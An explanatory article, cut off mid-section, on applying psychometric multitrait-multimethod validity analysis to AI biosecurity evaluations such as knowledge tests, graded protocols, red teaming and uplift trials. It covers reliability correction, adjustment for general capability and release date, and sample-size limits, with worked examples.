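# Convergent and discriminant validity in AI biosecurity assessment

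## How to test whether two measures capture the same thing

Convergent and discriminant validity are two kinds of evidence about whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent validity is evidence that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different things agree less than tests of the same thing. Both ideas come from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They matter to AI biosecurity because AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers use several kinds of test to assess whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, and the results often conflict, so someone has to decide which to believe. For example, a model might outscore specialists on a written exam but be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

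*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its Claude models with novices before release. The participants' gains on a task about acquiring bioweapons were part of the reason the company placed Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Its benchmark category includes both answers that a script can mark and answers that need a judge. These are quite different ways of scoring, so it makes sense to count them as separate methods, making four in total.

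In a knowledge test, a model answers a fixed set of questions alone, and a script or grader scores the answers against a key or rubric, usually as a percentage correct. According to *BioTIER* (2026), one widely used example is WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions on hazardous biology that developers treat as a stand-in for a model's capacity for misuse.

In protocol grading, a model writes an experimental plan or design and a grader gives it a mark, such as the share of rubric points it earned. The grader may be a panel of experts, a person with a rubric or a second AI model.

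In expert red teaming, specialists question a model at length, adapting their questions to its answers and often playing an attacker. They then give a rating or written judgement of what dangerous help the model could provide.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with an AI model or without one (typically with internet search instead), then report the difference in performance between the groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this gain over conventional tools should be a core measure of AI safety.

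None of the four methods is likely to replace the others, so it helps to have a principled way to compare their results. Most earlier biology benchmarks put a single query to a model, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out, so they don't test what a person can do by working with one over days. Uplift trials come closer to the real concern, but *BioTIER* calls them too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model itself.

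### Traits, methods and error

Suppose a driving school wants to know which of its learners can drive safely and which can give first aid. Neither ability can be observed directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct, or a trait when they are comparing several constructs. The school could test each ability with its own multiple-choice quiz, or it could have an examiner watch each learner drive and treat a dummy. The quiz and the examiner are two methods.

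Method variance is the differences in scores that come from how a test works rather than from its subject. A learner who is good at eliminating wrong answers picks up a few points on both quizzes, though neither is meant to test that skill. An examiner who favors confident people gives the same learners higher marks on both the road test and the test on the dummy.

To see whether two tests agree, researchers compute a correlation, written *r*. They express each learner's score on each test as the number of standard deviations above or below that test's average, multiply the learner's two figures together, and average the products over all learners. The result ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that most learners are about as far above or below average on one test as on the other, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.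 Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so the two sets can correlate strongly even if the examiner fails nearly everyone and nearly everyone passes the quiz.

Chance also affects scores, so a learner who retook the driving quiz the next morning would probably get a slightly different result. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to such random error. The school could estimate it by giving the quiz twice, or by splitting it into halves, and correlating the two sets of scores.

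The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as alike as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. An immediate retest is at the reliability end. Correlating two halves of a quiz is slightly closer to the validity end, because the questions in the halves are not identical.

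### The matrix and its four criteria

Campbell and Fiske complained that most validation studies of their time measured either a single trait by two methods or several traits by a single method. Results from either design are hard to interpret. For example, if a driving quiz and a first-aid quiz correlate at 0.6, careful people may be good at both driving and first aid, or some people may just be good at quizzes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods, with every trait measured by every method. The table of all the resulting correlations is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same logic to 56 AI benchmarks.

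Every entry in the matrix belongs to one of four kinds:

| | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Driving quiz with a repeat of the driving quiz (reliability) | Driving quiz with road examiner (validity value) |
| Different trait | Driving quiz with first-aid quiz | Driving quiz with first-aid examiner |

Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading it:

1. The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify looking further.
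2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its own row and column that share neither trait nor method.
3. Each validity value should exceed the correlations of the same tests with different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. If driving is closer to first aid than to map reading on the quizzes, it should be closer with the examiners too.

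The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. They included the second, which seems almost too obvious to state, because published tests kept failing it. The third is much harder to meet, and most of the studies they collected failed it.

Campbell and Fiske's invented example has three traits, A, B and C, each measured by three methods. Measurements of trait A by methods 1 and 2 correlate at 0.57. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when method 1 measures both, and at 0.22 when method 1 measures A and method 2 measures B. The correlation for trait A is therefore higher than both correlations between different traits. Campbell and Fiske took the drop from 0.51 to 0.22 as the sign of method variance, because the traits are the same and the only change is that the two measurements no longer share a method.

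They did not expect any two real methods to be wholly independent. Overlap between methods raises every correlation between them, including the validity values, so a validity value of 0.5 means little by itself. How far it exceeds the neighbouring correlations is still informative. Evidence of discrimination also covers only the traits measured. Showing that a test of A differs from tests of B and C does not show that it differs from a test of some unmeasured trait D.

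Applying the criteria takes judgement. In his student guide *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim compares it to a physician reading an x-ray, and says that a matrix with some violations can still support fairly strong validity. He adds that researchers seldom run the full design because it requires measuring every trait by every method, which is often impractical, and because it yields no single coefficient to report.

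### Two real matrices

A small matrix in the 1959 paper covers four tests of knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. Each topic had one test with verbal items and one with pictorial items. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
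| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The validity values are 0.61 for mechanical facts and 0.51 for electrical facts. Both are well above zero. Both also exceed the two correlations that share neither subject nor format, 0.49 and 0.45, although electrical facts scrape past by 0.02. Then the matrix runs into trouble. Mechanical and electrical facts correlate at 0.63 when both tests are verbal and at 0.64 when both are pictorial, which is more than either subject correlates with itself across formats. The third criterion fails for all four tests. (The fourth has nothing to work on, because two traits have only one relation between them.)

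Subtracting average correlations gives a rough estimate of how much format and subject each contribute. Schmitt and Stults described the procedure in *Methodology Review* in 1986, and it goes back to a 1961 paper by Stanley. Tests that share neither subject nor format correlate at 0.47 on average here, which estimates a general component that runs through every test. Tests that share a format average about 0.64, so format adds about 0.17. Tests that share a subject average 0.56, so subject adds 0.09. On these figures, format (words or pictures) mattered nearly twice as much as subject (gears or circuits). The psychologist Vernon used a different approximation and got similar proportions: 61% of the systematic variance for the general factor, a little over 21% for format and a little over 11% for subject.

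The large general component could be real competence, picked up through experience in industrial workshops. It could also come from features that all four tests may have shared and that have nothing to do with machines, such as multiple-choice questions, machine-read answer sheets, and test-takers who differed in motivation and in familiarity with tests. Campbell and Fiske said the component could not be interpreted without adding methods that differed more and traits that were less related. The same ambiguity applies to any set of tests on which the same people, or the same AI systems, always score highest.

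The failure is much worse in the second matrix. In 1934 Kelley and Krey measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, using both classmates' judgements and a word-association test. The validity values were 0.13, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.16. Across the two methods, only school drive correlated more strongly with itself than with every other trait. The four peer ratings correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.78, close to their reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Classmates seem to have formed a general opinion of each child and based all four ratings on it. Anyone who saw only the peer ratings would have concluded that honest children are courteous and driven, and could not have discovered the mistake from those ratings. A failure of convergence like this one leaves open whether both methods are bad, only one is, or the trait is not a single thing.

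A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three of the social-intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with mental-alertness subtests that used a different kind of task. These correlations suggest that social intelligence was not a separate ability.

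Campbell and Fiske then relabelled Thorndike's figures, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods. With the new labels, the same correlations showed some validity for comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) but not for memory (0.31). Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### Correcting for unreliability

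Random error complicates all these comparisons. It adds scatter to both sets of scores without making high scorers on one test any likelier to score high on the other, so it pulls every correlation towards zero, and it pulls hardest where the tests are noisiest. A weak correlation between two methods may therefore mean only that one of them is a poor instrument. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

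*r* (corrected) = *r* (observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the highest correlation they could be expected to show, even if they measured exactly the same thing, is the square root of the product of those reliabilities, or 0.67. If their observed correlation is 0.45, dividing it by 0.67 gives a corrected correlation of 0.67. The agreement is fairly strong, but measurement error made it look moderate.

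The idea entered the literature on the matrix about ten years after the original paper. Schmitt and Stults trace it to Jackson in 1969 and to Althauser and Heberlein in 1970, who wanted to separate method variance from random error. Applied to the mechanical and electrical tests, the formula gives:

| Pair of tests | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical facts, across formats | 0.61 | 0.71 |
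| Electrical facts, across formats | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Both subjects, verbal items | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Both subjects, pictorial items | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mechanical verbal with electrical pictorial | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Electrical verbal with mechanical pictorial | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Electrical facts had seemed the weaker of the two subjects, but the electrical tests were just noisier. Correcting for unreliability widens their margin over the nearest unrelated pair from 0.02 to about 0.10. The third criterion still fails because both validity values remain below 0.79 and 0.86. Noise doesn't explain the poor results for the schoolchildren's traits either. The word-association test had very low reliabilities, between 0.28 and 0.42, but even the corrected validity values reach only 0.18 to 0.28, while the corrected correlations among the peer ratings run from 0.80 to 0.92.

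The correction removes only random error, so method variance stays in the corrected figure. The learner with the knack for quizzes still has it the next morning, so the knack counts towards reliability. If a reliability estimate is too low, the corrected correlation will be too high, sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The formula also doesn't correct for a narrow sample. If everyone who takes the tests is about equally good, correlations and reliabilities both shrink. Campbell and Fiske warned that this problem is worse when the narrowing affects some traits more than others.

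### Latent-variable versions

Schmitt and Stults report two further objections from early critics. The criteria included no measure of how closely a matrix met them. They also rested on unstated assumptions: that traits and methods are unrelated, that a method affects all traits equally, and that methods are unrelated to one another. An examiner who grades driving fairly but first aid generously violates the assumption that a method affects all traits equally.

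Latent-variable models let researchers assess each test individually, whereas Stanley's subtraction assesses only the matrix as a whole. A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model infers from several observed scores. In the version used here, confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which trait and which method influence each test, and the model splits every score into a trait part, a method part and random error. It then estimates how strongly the trait and the method influence each test, and how the traits relate to one another after random error is removed. Researchers can also compare rival explanations of the same matrix by testing how well each fits.

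The full model estimates many unknowns from little data. Three traits and three methods make nine tests, which give 45 distinct numbers (36 correlations and nine variances). The model has 42 unknowns, which leaves three degrees of freedom for checking whether it is right.

Researchers often cannot estimate the full model properly. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the estimation frequently fails to settle on an answer, or settles on an impossible one such as a negative variance, even with simulated data built to suit the model. One simpler variant assumes that the methods are uncorrelated, and another drops one of the methods. These variants are easier to estimate because they assume part of what the researcher wanted to find out, and experts disagree on which to use.

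The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. Schmitt and Stults describe several reanalyses of one matrix from the 1959 paper, in which trainee psychologists were rated on five traits by staff, teammates and themselves. Jöreskog kept all five traits. Boruch and Wolins used the same technique but added a general factor, and found four. They doubted "cheerful", whereas Campbell and Fiske had doubted "unshakable poise". In Schmitt and Stults's reading, the techniques tend to agree when a matrix clearly passes or clearly fails, and to disagree on marginal cases.

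Marsh and colleagues propose returning to the 1959 criteria and keeping only the reliable part of the newer models. Their model treats each combination of trait and method as a separate latent variable, ideally measured by three or more items, instead of splitting scores into trait and method components. It estimates the correlations among these variables free of measurement error. The researcher then applies the criteria to these correlations, with a standard error for each comparison, to test whether one correlation is significantly higher than another. Marsh and colleagues list five criteria instead of the original four because they separate the pattern of correlations among traits from the average level of those correlations.

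They tried this on 18,047 eighth-graders in four countries, with five traits (self-concept, two kinds of motivation, aspirations and achievement) in five school subjects. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average, against 0.15 for different traits in different subjects, which clearly met the second criterion. The margin on the third criterion was only 0.04. Achievement behaved differently from the other traits. Test scores in mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.82, so a pupil's physics score measured nearly the same thing as their biology score. Each achievement measure was a single score, so the model could not correct it for measurement error as it did with the questionnaires.

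The other change is to treat traits and methods equally, which follows from the effect of relabeling Thorndike's table. In the pupils' data, self-concept in mathematics correlates at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference is +0.16, a success, when testing whether self-concept is a real trait, but −0.16, a failure, when testing whether attitudes to mathematics form a coherent trait. The two differences always sum to zero, so no set of tests can do well on both questions.

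Even for this sturdier approach, Marsh and colleagues advise at least two traits and two methods, preferably three or more of each, and more than 200 test-takers as a conservative minimum.

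## What agreement between biorisk tests would have to look like

A multitrait-multimethod matrix for biorisk would have AI models in place of learners, and laboratory skills in place of driving and first aid. Suitable traits include cell culture (growing living cells outside an organism), DNA assembly (joining short pieces of DNA into a longer one) and acquisition planning (working out how to obtain materials and equipment). At least one trait should have nothing to do with biology. Electronics repair would work, because all four methods can measure it:

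| Method | Cell culture | Electronics repair |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Questions about keeping cells healthy | Questions about faults in circuits |
| Protocol grading | A written plan for growing harmless cells, with a mark | A written plan for fixing an amplifier, with a mark |
| Expert red teaming | Cell biologists question the model and rate its help | Technicians question the model and rate its help |
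| Uplift trial | Novices grow cells with or without the model | Novices fix the amplifier with or without the model |

Measuring four traits with four methods takes 16 tests, which have 120 correlations between them. Of these, 24 are between tests of the same trait by different methods (the validity values), 24 are between tests of different traits by the same method, and 72 are between tests that share neither trait nor method.

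The matrix includes electronics repair as a contrast trait because Campbell and Fiske recommended including traits that researchers expect to be unrelated. Without one, a high correlation between the cell-culture and DNA-assembly tests is ambiguous, since people often learn and write about the two skills together. If the electronics tests correlate with the biology tests just as strongly, biology isn't the explanation. The matrix needs DNA assembly as well, because a cell-culture test could easily differ from a test of something as distant as electronics repair and still measure general laboratory knowledge.

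Gaps in the matrix can create false patterns. Suppose evaluators use knowledge tests for cell culture and DNA assembly, but only expert red teaming for acquisition planning, where an answer key is hard to write. Scores for the two laboratory skills might correlate with each other and not with scores for acquisition planning only because both skills were tested in the same format.

The methods also need to be really different. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod scheme for language models in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translation. This is a reasonable way to study how stable a model's answers are, but rewording a question is close to a retest, so agreement between paraphrases is mostly evidence of reliability. The scheme also pairs each kind of prompt change with a single trait, so it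 has no correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

Biorisk methods can overlap less visibly, through shared scoring or shared raters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial in which novices used AI models to write a plan related to a biological weapon. The AI developer scored the plans on a rubric covering 14 areas, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Its outcome is a graded protocol, so its results would probably agree with those of other protocol grading whether or not either one predicts what happens in a laboratory.

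Having the same raters score two traits together can greatly inflate the correlation between them. In a 1954 study by Borgatta that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, observers of group discussions rated each person's popularity and expansiveness (roughly, how many other people they like) as part of one task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.47 when the participants judged one another on the same traits in two separate tasks. If a panel of experts rates a model's help with cell culture and DNA assembly in one sitting, the correlation between those ratings may well be inflated too.

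Ideally, the people applying one method also don't know the results of another. In the study of trainee psychologists, the staff saw the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate ratings and the trainees' self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. Seeing the teammates' ratings may have contributed to the gap, though there are other possible reasons, such as staff and teammates both judging from the outside. Red teamers who know that a model has just beaten specialists on a virology exam could be influenced in much the same way.

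### Models, tasks or participants

To compute a correlation, researchers need a set of things scored on both tests. In the driving school these were learners. In biorisk testing they could be AI models, laboratory tasks or human participants, and the correlation would mean something different in each case.

When models are the unit of analysis, tests agree if they rank the models in the same order. Such agreement matters to a company or regulator deciding which models need stricter safeguards.

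If tasks are the unit, agreement would mean that the tasks on which a model scores best are also the tasks where it helps people most. This matters for deciding which topics to guard. Using tasks as the unit also limits which traits can be compared. Growing cells and joining DNA are separate tasks, so no task has a score for both skills. The traits would have to be skills that every task involves, such as planning and troubleshooting.

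When participants are the unit of analysis, two tests agree if people who write better plans with AI also do better in the laboratory. Researchers can then sometimes use the plans as a substitute for laboratory work. But a model's score on a knowledge test is the same for everyone who used that model, so it can't correlate with anything across those people. And if each person works either with AI or without it, no participant has an individual uplift score.

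Two test methods can agree on which model is better but disagree on which task the models are better at. Suppose model X scores 90% on cell-culture questions and 70% on DNA-assembly questions, but 60% and 80% on graded protocols for the same skills. Model Y scores 30 points lower on everything. X beats Y on both methods, but both models seem better at cell culture on the questions and better at DNA assembly on the protocols.

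Whatever the unit, its scores have to vary. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, which jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. A task that every model passes doesn't help rank models. If a model passes nearly every task, its scores have almost no variation to correlate across tasks.

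### Uplift trials with models as the unit

Knowledge tests are well suited to comparing models. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. Those runs are enough to fill a column of the matrix and estimate its reliability.

An uplift trial usually measures one difference between two groups of people, for one set of models and one kind of user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for example, mainly compares novices with AI to novices without it. The trial involved several models, but the result describes the effect of access to AI and doesn't rank the models.

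Reflection's trial did compare models, but only two, its own Beam and Kimi K3. A correlation across two models is always 1 or −1, unless their scores tie on a test. The company reported a small sample and a significant outlier, and said it could conclude only that neither model offers novices material uplift. Even this conclusion seems too strong, because a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

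Filling the column properly would take many participants. A trial of one skill would need 450, with 50 novices for each of eight models and 50 more working without AI. Covering the 27 models that Justen tested would take 1,400. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes earlier hands-on laboratory studies as rare, and as having ten or fewer participants, a short duration, or both. One such pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to produce statistically significant results. The paper recommends that future studies focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance.

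Even 50 people per model would give noisy scores. If about half of each group succeeds, each model's measured success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or a variance of 50. Suppose the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. The reliability of the scores is then 25/(25 + 50), or 0.33. Even a perfect test of the same skill would be expected to correlate with them at no more than about 0.58, the square root of 0.33.

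If one trial includes all the models, the control group doesn't affect the correlation, because subtracting the same number from every model's result leaves the correlation unchanged. But when researchers combine separate trials, one model can appear more dangerous than another because the novices in its control group were worse at searching the internet. The type of user also matters, since a model that explains the basics clearly might help beginners most, while a different model might help trained biologists most.

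### Two invented matrices

The correlations in this table are invented. They cover two skills and two methods, with models as the unit.

| Pair of tests | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture: knowledge test with graded protocol | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DNA assembly: knowledge test with graded protocol | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Cell culture with DNA assembly, both knowledge tests | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Cell culture with DNA assembly, both graded protocols | 0.45 | 0.75 |
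| Cell-culture knowledge test with DNA-assembly protocol | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DNA-assembly knowledge test with cell-culture protocol | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Matrix 1 passes because a model's score on cell-culture questions correlates more strongly with its score on cell-culture protocols (0.70) than with its score on DNA-assembly questions (0.45). Subtracting averages, as for the mechanical and electrical tests, gives a general component of 0.35. Sharing a skill adds 0.35 to the correlation between two tests, while sharing a format adds only 0.10.

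Matrix 2 fails even though its two methods correlate at 0.60 for each skill. A paper that reported only this figure would probably persuade most readers that both methods measure the skill. But different skills correlate at 0.75 when the format is the same. Sharing a skill adds 0.05 to the general component of 0.55, and sharing a format adds 0.20. Questions about DNA assembly would therefore predict a model's grades on cell-culture protocols almost as well as questions about cell culture would.

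In the full matrix, researchers could also check how the traits relate to each other. Scores for cell culture and DNA assembly should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores for electronics repair, whichever method researchers use.

### How general capability produces false agreement

The 0.55 in matrix 2 links tests that share neither a skill nor a format. The likeliest source is general capability, the single dimension on which strong models beat weak ones across most benchmarks, whatever the subject. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models with the same general capability. If A and B are the tests and G is a measure of general capability, the formula is:

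partial *r* = (*r*AB − *r*AG × *r*BG) / √((1 − *r*AG²) × (1 − *r*BG²))

Suppose two biology tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.90 each with general capability. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, between them. The partial correlation controlling for general capability is therefore (0.80 − 0.81) / √(0.19 × 0.19), or about −0.05, where 0.19 is 1 − 0.90². General capability accounts for essentially all of the agreement between the two tests.

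The same 0.80 could also reflect real agreement about biology. If each test correlated with general capability at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Telling these two cases apart requires a reliable measure of general capability. If the measure in the first example had a reliability of only 0.8, random error would reduce its correlations with the tests from 0.90 to about 0.80, and the partial correlation would be about 0.43, which could be mistaken for real agreement about biology.

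A test's name is a poor guide to how much it depends on general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found a correlation of 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use to study how to supervise advanced AI. The scoring method can matter as much as the subject. The paper also compared two scores for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In language models, one score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at 0.20.

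Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, applied this adjustment to the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging where objects are. Before the adjustment, the correlations between different benchmarks were all zero or higher and averaged 0.487. After they estimated general capability from nine other benchmarks and controlled for it, the average correlation, ignoring sign, fell to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The correlation between ERQA and EmbSpatial, for example, fell from 0.729 to 0.197.

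Some pairs hardly changed after the adjustment for general capability. For example, two benchmarks that ask a model to point to a place in an image correlated at 0.860 before it and 0.801 after. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that these two measure the same specific ability. They may be right, but the agreement could also come from the answer format, since the adjustment doesn't remove method variance. These are the only two of the 12 benchmarks that require image coordinates, and the other ten are multiple choice.

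It is safer to measure general capability with tests from outside the set being compared. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests removing the main dimension of the benchmarks' own correlations. Navasardyan and Davtyan object to estimating general capability from inside the set, because the resulting dimension includes whatever the benchmarks share. If most of the benchmarks test biology, that could include real skill in biology.

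A partial correlation near zero would give no reason to think that a biology test picks up a separate biological skill, so the test would be a bad way to find a model that is unusually dangerous for its general capability. A model could still be harmful, because general capability alone may let it help a novice culture cells. A biology test that tracks general capability would still flag such a model.

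Researchers could learn more by testing pairs of models that differ only in how much biology their training covered. The audit allows a similar comparison for robotics, because many of its robotics models are versions of a named open model with extra training for physical tasks. If two biorisk tests both measure biological skill, both should show a difference between the models in each pair.

### Release dates

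Steady improvement over time, like general capability, can make unrelated tests correlate. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate across a school even if tall children know no more words than short children of the same age. If two otherwise unrelated tests each correlate at 0.90 with models' release dates, they will correlate with each other at about 0.81. The models Justen tested were released between November 2022 and April 2025, and their biology scores rose dramatically over that period. Almost any two tests whose scores rose over those years would correlate across those models.

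*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) measured this effect on a leaderboard of general AI benchmarks, where each entry was one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Among the 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main dimension (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting for date reduced that dimension's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

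That drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. When Zhu counted each underlying model once instead of counting each configuration separately, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points and passed the threshold.

The date adjustment can also remove too much. Newer models really are better, and Zhu notes that the adjustment removes that progress along with everything else that changes over time. Zhu suggests comparing models released at about the same time. This avoids the trend but leaves fewer models, and they are likely to be closer in ability, which weakens every correlation.

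A group of tests can still be useful if it doesn't form a separate dimension. Four of the benchmarks on the leaderboard stood in for paid professional work, and they formed no dimension of their own. Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A single average accounted for 77% of the variation, and a summary with three dimensions accounted for 81%. The three-dimension summary also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the gain is not evidence that the four measure something distinct. The gain also reversed with a different family of prediction models. For biorisk, the equivalent check would be whether adding a cell-culture test to a measure of general capability improves predictions of laboratory results.

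### How many models are enough

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate its confidence interval is the Fisher transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which converts *r* to a scale where the error is roughly normal. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models.

For *r* = 0.80 and eight models, *z* is 1.10 and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.22 to 1.98. Converted back to correlations, it runs from about 0.22 to 0.96. The true agreement could be weak or nearly perfect. More models narrow the interval, though slowly:

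| Number of models | 95% interval for *r* = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 27 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

Real data give similar results. Navasardyan and Davtyan correlated the main dimension of their robotics benchmarks with a popular ranking of chatbots. Only ten models appeared in both, and the correlation was 0.624, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.97. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) allowed even smaller samples. It reports that a single component explains 90% of the variance in a core set of five benchmarks, but it required only five models to include a correlation between two benchmarks.

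The problem is worse for the comparisons that the criteria require. In invented matrix 1, the validity values of 0.70 had to exceed correlations of 0.45. With eight models, the interval for 0.70 runs from −0.01 to 0.94, and the interval for 0.45 runs from −0.37 to 0.88. If the two correlations were independent, a difference of that size would need about 56 models to be significant. They share a test, so an exact calculation would differ somewhat. The partial correlation of −0.05 calculated earlier has an interval from about −0.77 to 0.73 with eight models, so the true value could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

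These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but many are versions of one another. Ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten unrelated models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accounts for this by resampling whole model families when it computes intervals.

### Conditions for measuring one construct

If several tests measure one construct, such as a model's ability to help someone culture cells, the following conditions should hold. They apply to a single ability, not to a composite such as overall biological risk, whose parts need not correlate.

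1. The evaluators choose the unit (models, tasks or participants) before they see the scores, and every unit has a score on every test.
2. The tests cover at least two biological traits and one unrelated trait, and every method measures every trait.
3. The methods don't share questions, rubrics, graders or raters, and the people applying one method don't know the results of another.
4. Scores on each test vary enough to separate the units. The evaluators know each test's reliability and correct the correlations for it.
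5. Different methods for the same trait correlate above a minimum that the evaluators set in advance. The lower end of the confidence interval has to clear it, as well as the estimate.
6. These validity values exceed the correlations between different traits, with or without a shared method, by more than sampling error could explain. The traits also relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.
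7. The average correlation among traits is similar for each method. Marsh and colleagues take a large difference as a sign that at least one method has a strong effect of its own.
8. The tests of the same trait still agree, and still agree more than tests of different traits, after adjustment for release date and for general capability as measured by outside tests.
9. The sample contains enough independent units to make these comparisons. With models as the unit, this probably means at least 50, with close relatives counted as partial duplicates.

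## Fifty-six AI benchmarks: subject against test format

Developers of AI benchmarks often don't check them against other tests of the same thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers intended, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar things. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

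*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), by Meera Desai and colleagues, makes such comparisons for 56 benchmarks at once. Almost none concern biology, but the study applies Campbell and Fiske's questions to real AI scores and shows the results.

### Sorting the benchmarks

Desai and colleagues scored 53 models from 31 model families. Seventeen of the benchmarks cover four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 cover seven safety concepts: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (turning down harmless ones), bias, ethics, privacy, detection of unsafe text, and unsafe behavior.

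These benchmarks can't fill a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, because nobody designed them as a set. A full matrix would need, for example, both a multiple-choice and an open-answer test of every concept. Developers also give only loose descriptions of what they measure, and few benchmarks, if any, have been validated well enough to serve as a standard for the rest.

The researchers therefore gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label. For example, the developers of one dataset said it was about "content safety" and the developers of another said theirs tested "safety discrimination capabilities", so the researchers labeled both "safety detection". They then asked whether benchmarks with the same label agreed more than benchmarks with different labels. If two benchmarks with the same label disagree, one may be a bad test, or their developers may have meant different things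 by the same word.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' ranks on two benchmarks instead of their scores. It shows whether the benchmarks put the models in the same order, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

Eight benchmarks were excluded before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, which left too little variation to rank the models. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results, and inspection showed that the scores depended on answer format.

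One of those four, bAbI, shows how badly format can distort a score. The instructions told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instructions got them wrong. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52. Only three models were available for the comparison with HELM, so milder problems of this kind could easily remain in the 48 benchmarks that passed.

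### One shared ability or two

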